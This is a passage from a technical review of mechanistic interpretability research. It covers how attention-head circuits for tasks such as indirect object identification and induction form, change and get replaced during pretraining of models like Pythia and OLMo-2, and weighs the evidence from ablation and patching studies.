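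The same rule failed in OLMo. All five selected heads were mainly sinks, but removing three of them individually lowered performance by 6 to 17 points, while removing the five heads chosen after excluding sinks had almost no effect. One of those three sinks, L12·H8, also belongs to OLMo's final induction circuit. A head can therefore be mainly a sink and still contribute to a task. The claim that induction heads stop contributing when they become sinks rests on ablations of four heads, three in Pythia and one in OLMoE.

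These tests cover only finished models, each trained once. They don't show whether attention patterns are a better or worse guide to a head's causal role earlier in training.

### Necessity over a whole pretraining run

Li and Subramani measured necessity at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which has 256 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks. Eight come from the main stage of training, which covers about 4 trillion tokens. The other two come from separate final phases, each of which added about 51 billion tokens of selected data while lowering the learning rate.

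At each checkpoint, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each of 500 inputs per task. They put a component on the task's list if it appeared in at least 95 percent of these circuits. They then measured reuse, which is the average share of an input's circuit that is on the list:

reuse = average over inputs of |Cᵢ ∩ S| / |Cᵢ|,

where Cᵢ is the circuit for input i and S is the task's list. With circuits containing 10 percent of the model's components, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 percent depending on the task. Most of the fall came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse stayed between 19 and 26 percent on IOI and was lower on the other tasks.

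Reuse compares different inputs at one checkpoint, so it doesn't measure whether a circuit's membership is stable during training. Two invented models, each with two inputs, show the difference.

| | Early: input 1 | Early: input 2 | Late: input 1 | Late: input 2 | Reuse at each checkpoint | Change between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | heads 1, 2 | heads 1, 2 | heads 3, 4 | heads 3, 4 | 100% | every head replaced |
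| Model B | heads 1, 2 | heads 3, 4 | heads 1, 2 | heads 3, 4 | 0% | none |

The fall in OLMo-2-1B therefore shows that the components the model relied on came to vary more between inputs, at least as EAP-IG ranks them, not that components left the circuit.

Necessity was hard to measure for most tasks because the model could barely do them, so removing a circuit could not lower accuracy much further. During the main stage, accuracy stayed near chance on addition, science questions and a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. IOI was the clearest exception. For IOI circuits containing 30 percent of the components, necessity was between 50 and 70 percent from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, but only 9 to 13 percent after the final phases.

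The model may have developed backups, but the drop has other possible causes. Li and Subramani made a new list of components at every checkpoint, and reuse on IOI also fell in the final phases, to 7 percent for the smaller circuits. If fewer components met the 95 percent requirement, the list would have been shorter and removing those components would have done less harm. Necessity also falls if the random control does more damage, even when removing the circuit does as much damage as before.

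The colour task shows how much the control can matter in a model this small. After the final phases, the model answered 93–98 percent of the questions correctly. Removing the larger circuit lowered accuracy to 28–30 percent, but removing a random set of the same size lowered it to 38–63 percent. For the smaller circuit, removing a random set of the same size lowered accuracy as much as removing the circuit did.

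## The same algorithm carried out by different heads

The heads in a circuit can change during training while the algorithm stays the same, because a new head may take over the role of an old one. A researcher who wants to explain how a model performs a task may therefore care less about which heads the circuit contains than about whether it has a head for every step of the algorithm.

### Completeness by role

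A role is one step of an algorithm, and H_r(t) is the set of components that perform role r at checkpoint t. A circuit is complete by role at t if every H_r(t) contains at least one component and each role's output reaches the components that use it. Completeness by a fixed list instead requires particular components, usually those of the final circuit.

The two standards can give different results for most of a training run. In this invented example, induction needs a previous-token head and an induction head, and the final circuit consists of heads 2 and 3.

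| Tokens seen | Previous-token role | Induction role | Recall of final circuit | Every role filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | head 1 | none | 0% | no |
| 5 billion | head 1 | head 4 | 0% | yes |
| 60 billion | head 3 | head 4 | 50% | yes |
| 300 billion (end) | head 3 | head 2 | 100% | yes |

At 5 billion tokens the model has a working induction circuit, although neither of its heads is in the final circuit. A head can also stay on the list but change function, as one name mover in Pythia-160m did when it became an induction head. Every head on the list can therefore be present while none performs one of the circuit's roles.

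Completeness by role is easier to satisfy than strict completeness, because one name mover fills its role even if the researcher has missed ten backups. Completeness by role also depends on identifying the right roles. For example, the standard account of induction has no role for duplicate-token heads, although they affect induction in OLMoE.

Several heads can share a role, so testing heads one at a time can miss it. Gao and Gao removed 288 heads from Llama-3.2-3B one at a time, and no single removal changed the margin between the right and wrong label by more than 0.12 nats. But removing together the 20 of them that seemed to look up and copy the right label lowered the margin by 0.56 nats, while removing 20 random heads had no effect.

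### The IOI algorithm in Pythia

A simple algorithm for indirect object identification is to find the two names, detect which one occurs twice, and predict the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how heads in GPT-2 small carry it out. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write a mostly positional signal at the last token, such as "don't attend to the first name". Name movers in layers 9 to 11 use this signal in their queries, so they attend to the other name and copy it.

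Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia models keep using this algorithm when the heads that carry it out change. They identified the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160m and divided it into three steps.

| Step | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | induction and duplicate-token heads | mark the name that has occurred before |
| Inhibition | S-inhibition heads | write which name to avoid |
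| Output | name movers and copy-suppression heads | raise the right name's score or lower the wrong one's |

Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small they hurt performance by lowering the correct name's score, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help on balance, because they lower the repeated name's score more.

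To measure each step they used path patching, which changes the output of one group of heads but lets the change reach the prediction only through a chosen group of later components, the receivers. For each step, they calculated

ratio = effect of ablating the step's heads / effect of ablating everything that feeds the same receivers,

with both effects measured on the logit difference. Suppose that ablating the S-inhibition heads, with the change passing only through the name movers, lowers the logit difference by 1.8. If ablating everything upstream of the name movers lowers it by 3, the ratio is 60 percent.

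They chose the heads separately at each checkpoint, using the role tests and the ablation requirement described earlier. For S-inhibition heads, they also required that removing the positional part of the heads' signal, while keeping the part about the name itself, lower the logit difference and shift the name movers' attention from the right name to the wrong one.

Tigges and colleagues applied the test to four models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used every checkpoint of the smallest model after its circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints for the others. The ratios were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the output step. None shifted abruptly when heads changed roles. In Pythia-160m, for example, the output step stayed above 70 percent even after one of its name movers lost that role.

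This is good evidence that new heads took over the old steps, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stayed the same, because a ratio of 50 percent means that components outside the step account for half of the effect. If the effects multiplied, ratios of 70, 50 and 50 percent would mean that only about 18 percent of the total effect passes through all three steps. Real effects may not multiply, but three stable ratios still don't show that the full chain accounts for most of the model's performance.

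Tigges and colleagues also identified the algorithm in the final model and then looked for it at earlier checkpoints. A different mechanism that worked early and later faded would appear only as part of the unexplained remainder. They tested only checkpoints at which every type of head had already appeared, so the results can't show when the circuit became complete by role or whether the model used another algorithm before that. Their separate measurements of when heads emerge give a rough date, with name movers appearing between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, during or just before the model learns IOI.

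The ratio combines duplicate-token and induction heads, so it could also stay the same if a model switched from one type to the other in the detection step during training. Pythia-160m detects the repeated name without duplicate-token heads, while the larger models use them. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more algorithms than IOI does, and that all their models come from one family.

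### Six seeds of a small model

Training the same design from different random seeds shows how arbitrary the choice of heads is. Xu used six seeds to train the 51-million-parameter model that retrieves a code word from a story. The model has eight layers of 16 heads. It learned the task in all six runs, but the heads whose output became much more varied during learning were different in each run.

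| Seed | Heads selected by their participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 42 | L0·H3, L0·H6, L0·H14, L0·H15 |
| 271 | L6·H1, L6·H10, L7·H9, L7·H15 |
| 149 | L6·H2, L6·H5, L6·H6, L6·H7, L7·H13 |
| 256 | L5·H10, L6·H2, L6·H4, L7·H6, L7·H13 |
| 123 | L5·H5, L6·H5, L6·H11, L7·H2, L7·H4, L7·H13 |
| 314 | L5·H7, L5·H14, L5·H15, L7·H0, L7·H5 |

Of the 15 possible pairs of seeds, 12 have no selected head in common. But heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so a head's number means little across runs. The layers are more informative. Seed 42 uses the first layer, while the other five seeds use the last three layers.

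Xu then compared the models from two seeds, removing each seed's heads from both models. The table shows how accurately the models recalled the code word, at step 4,000 for seed 42 and step 2,000 for seed 271.

| Heads removed | Seed 42 | Seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| the four selected in seed 42 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| the four selected in seed 271 | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |
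| all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 | 82.6% | not reported |

Seed 42 barely uses its last two layers for this task. Seed 271 does use them, but removing the four first-layer heads selected in seed 42 hurts its performance slightly more than removing the heads selected in seed 271 itself. This conflicts with Xu's summary that all six seeds use different heads and that removing another seed's heads has no effect. Xu offers a second interpretation, that both seeds use the same four first-layer heads and seed 271 adds heads in later layers.

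That would be an unlikely coincidence if the seeds started from different weights, since there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from a layer of 16. Seed 271 may depend on its whole first layer, so that removing any four heads there would do similar damage. Xu reports a control with other first-layer heads only for seed 42.

The experiment shows that the same task doesn't require heads in the same layers. It is less clear whether the six models use the same algorithm. In seed 42, the four heads give the code word 14 to 27 percent of their attention, while the other first-layer heads give it at most 6 percent. Xu doesn't report this measurement for the other seeds, so the heads in those models could be finding the word in another way.

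### Binding, matching and transport

There is evidence from a larger model that different heads can fill the same roles at different points in one training run. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They divided the retrieval of a value into three roles. For example, a text might pair "dax" with 7 and "wug" with 4, then repeat "dax".

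- A binding head attends from 7 back to "dax", which links the value to its key.
- A matching head attends from the second "dax" to 7 rather than to 4.
- A transport head writes an output that raises the score of 7 above that of 4.

They score each head for each role. The matching score of head h, for example, is

B_h = α_h(q, v⁺) − α_h(q, v⁻),

where α_h(q, v) is the attention from the repeated key q to a value v, and v⁺ and v⁻ are the right and wrong values. Binding became usable before matching. The highest-ranked heads changed as the circuit formed, and the top group from an early checkpoint shared no heads with the final one. Chen, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the relation between the three roles stays fixed, not the heads that fill them.

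Their tests look for the same three roles at every checkpoint, so the results can show whether each role is filled but not whether the roles themselves change. Even if the top-scoring heads are all replaced, the earlier ones may still be working, because small changes in score can reorder heads with similar scores. The causal tests of all three roles come from two runs of a smaller, 160-million-parameter model, so they don't show which heads were necessary in the larger one.

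Whether they tracked heads by role or from a fixed list affected one of their findings. They compared two runs that used the same data in a different order. Early in training, one run saw examples chosen to teach retrieval. When they tracked heads by role, that run was better at matching both early and at the end of training. When they tracked a fixed set of heads, it was better only early. A researcher who measured only the fixed set could have concluded that the early examples had no lasting effect on matching.

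### The order in which roles appear in OLMo-2

Heads can also take on the roles in a circuit one at a time. Gao and Gao looked for this in OLMo-2, using the task in which a model must infer which invented label goes with each kind of sentence. In their account, each label token stores the class of the sentence before it, and later heads find the stored class that matches the new sentence and copy its label. A separate signal, which depends on whether any label has occurred twice, controls whether those heads do this search. Without that signal, the heads attend mostly to the first token and copy nothing, which Gao and Gao call the null action.

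The tests covered six checkpoints of the 1B model and five of the 7B model. Each prompt had four examples, which used either two labels twice each or four labels once each.

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | present at 21 billion tokens, the first checkpoint | present at 42 billion, the first checkpoint |
| Null action when no label repeats | appears between 315 and 839 billion | present at 42 billion |
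| Retrieving a label by class | never appears | appears by 630 billion |

Gao and Gao describe this as a fixed order of assembly and argue that the dependencies require it, but the full order comes from combining two runs, neither of which shows all of it. In the 1B model, copying appears before the null action, but retrieval never appears. In the 7B model, copying and the null action are both present from the first checkpoint.

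The null action is clear in the 1B model. On prompts without repeated labels, the model still gave a label 60 to 73 percent of the time at the first three checkpoints and 3 to 17 percent of the time at the last three. The evidence for retrieval is weaker. At 630 billion tokens, the 7B model was right on 20 of 30 prompts. If guesses were right half the time, guessing would do at least this well about once in 20 tries. The margin was also positive at the end of training, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

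For this task, measuring completeness by role is more useful than listing heads. The 1B model can copy labels and withhold them, but it never learns to match classes. Its circuit is therefore still missing a step at 4 trillion tokens, even if its list of heads is stable.

### Information that the model cannot yet use

A model may contain the information for a step without performing it. *Detection Without Suppression*, listed at ICML, reports that accuracy on IOI falls below chance during training before it recovers. The dip occurred in all 15 training runs examined, across two model families and three sizes.

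In Pythia-160M, accuracy during the dip was 41 percent, worse than choosing between the names at random. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could tell with 99 percent accuracy whether the name at the second mention was a repeat. This doesn't show that any head had learned to detect repeats, or that the model detected them before it could use that information, because the same kind of probe was already about 89 percent accurate before any training. Untrained attention mixes earlier tokens into every position, which may give the probe enough information to identify a repeat.

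Patching gives better evidence of what the model does with the repetition. The researchers replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a name that appeared only once.

| Stage of training | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| during the dip | +0.94 |
| after recovery | −4.13 |

During the dip, the second mention pushes the model towards the wrong name, but after recovery the model needs it to predict the right one. The S-inhibition heads have no large measurable effect during the dip, though they eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers.

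*Copying Before Suppression* attributes the dip to heads that copy the repeated name before the model has learned to suppress it. Replacing the output of those heads improved predictions at the lowest point of the dip, and changing the name they read also changed the name they supported. Removing the direction that encodes repetition made predictions worse, so the encoded repetition doesn't seem to cause the dip. This is compatible with the patching result, because replacing the second mention also removes a name to copy, while removing the direction leaves the name in place.

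A model with heads for only some of the roles can thus do worse than a model with none, which would guess. Tigges and colleagues probably did not test the period when the dip occurs, since they began only after S-inhibition heads had a measurable effect. Counting how many roles have heads would be a misleading measure of progress here. A better test would check that later heads use each role's output correctly.

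### When new heads mean a new algorithm

Whether two checkpoints use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. If the IOI algorithm is described only as "predict the name that occurs once", every model that can do the task uses it. If the description includes the exact weights, the algorithm changes with every training step. A claim that the algorithm stayed the same needs a description between these extremes that specifies the steps and the information passed between them.

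In the inhibition step, the S-inhibition heads could write the position to avoid or the name to avoid, and either would work on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A researcher could tell which one they write by patching in the heads' output from "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", where the repeated name comes first.

| What the heads write | Signal in the original sentence | Signal after patching | Expected preference after patching |
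|---|---|---|---|
| a position | avoid the second name | avoid the first name | John |
| a name | avoid John | avoid Anna | no clear preference |

If new heads replaced the old ones but the patched model still preferred John, we could fairly say that they were carrying out the same step. If the preference disappeared, the new heads would still prevent the model from repeating a name, but by a different method. Tigges and colleagues' further condition for S-inhibition heads guards against this change because it requires the positional signal to matter.

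Gao and Gao use a similar standard to compare models from different developers. They count a connection as the same if an intervention has an effect in the same direction, the effect's confidence interval excludes zero, and a matched control has almost no effect. The size of the effect may differ. By this standard, they find the same labelling algorithm in three models, even though the heads that look up labels affect the prediction directly in Llama and partly through later layers in Qwen.

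Applying the same standard to checkpoints suggests that one connection in OLMo-2 7B did change: the duplicate-token heads' influence on the rest of the circuit reversed during training. Early on, removing these heads made the model more likely to give a label when none repeated. By the end, removing them made it less likely to do so. This result comes from only 30 prompts at each checkpoint and needs a larger test.

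Behaviour on harder inputs can also reveal a difference. In Xu's small model, seed 271 reached 66 percent accuracy when the code word was further away and the text contained distractions, while seed 42 reached 33 percent. Xu links this to seed 271's use of more layers. But in Xu's ablation results, seed 42's accuracy on the harder test is 94 percent at step 800 and 22 percent at step 4,000, with the same four heads necessary at both steps. If those figures are right, the circuit's abilities changed greatly while its most important heads stayed the same. The figures need checking, because Xu reports accuracy on the easier test at step 800 as 98 percent in one place and about 50 percent in another.

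Researchers can also force the algorithm to change by changing the task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on IOI sentences whose answer was the repeated name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark", and searched for the circuit again as training continued. To give the new answer, the model could keep detecting the repeated name and reverse only the inhibition step, which would preserve most of the old algorithm. It could also bypass detection and copy the most recent name, which would replace the old algorithm even if the same name movers did the copying.

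### When the particular head matters

To edit a model's weights or watch a head for signs of trouble, a researcher has to know which head performs a role, as well as what the role is. Suppose she switches off a name mover in Pythia-160m at 10 billion tokens to stop the model from copying names. If training continues, other heads may take over the copying. In the finished model, the same head is an induction head, so switching it off there would remove an induction head rather than a name mover.

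A fixed list of heads may be reliable over a short stretch of training. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, Xu found the same five induction heads before and after about 0.5 billion tokens of further training on a different collection of web text. That is a small fraction of the tens or hundreds of billions of tokens over which heads changed in Pythia, and both collections were English web pages. The result doesn't show how long the list would remain correct, or whether it would remain correct after training on code or another language.

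A researcher who has to act on particular heads can therefore find them again by their role. After each period of training, she would repeat the role tests on every head and ablate those that pass, with matched controls. She would also need to test the old heads, since some may now carry out a different step and still affect the task.
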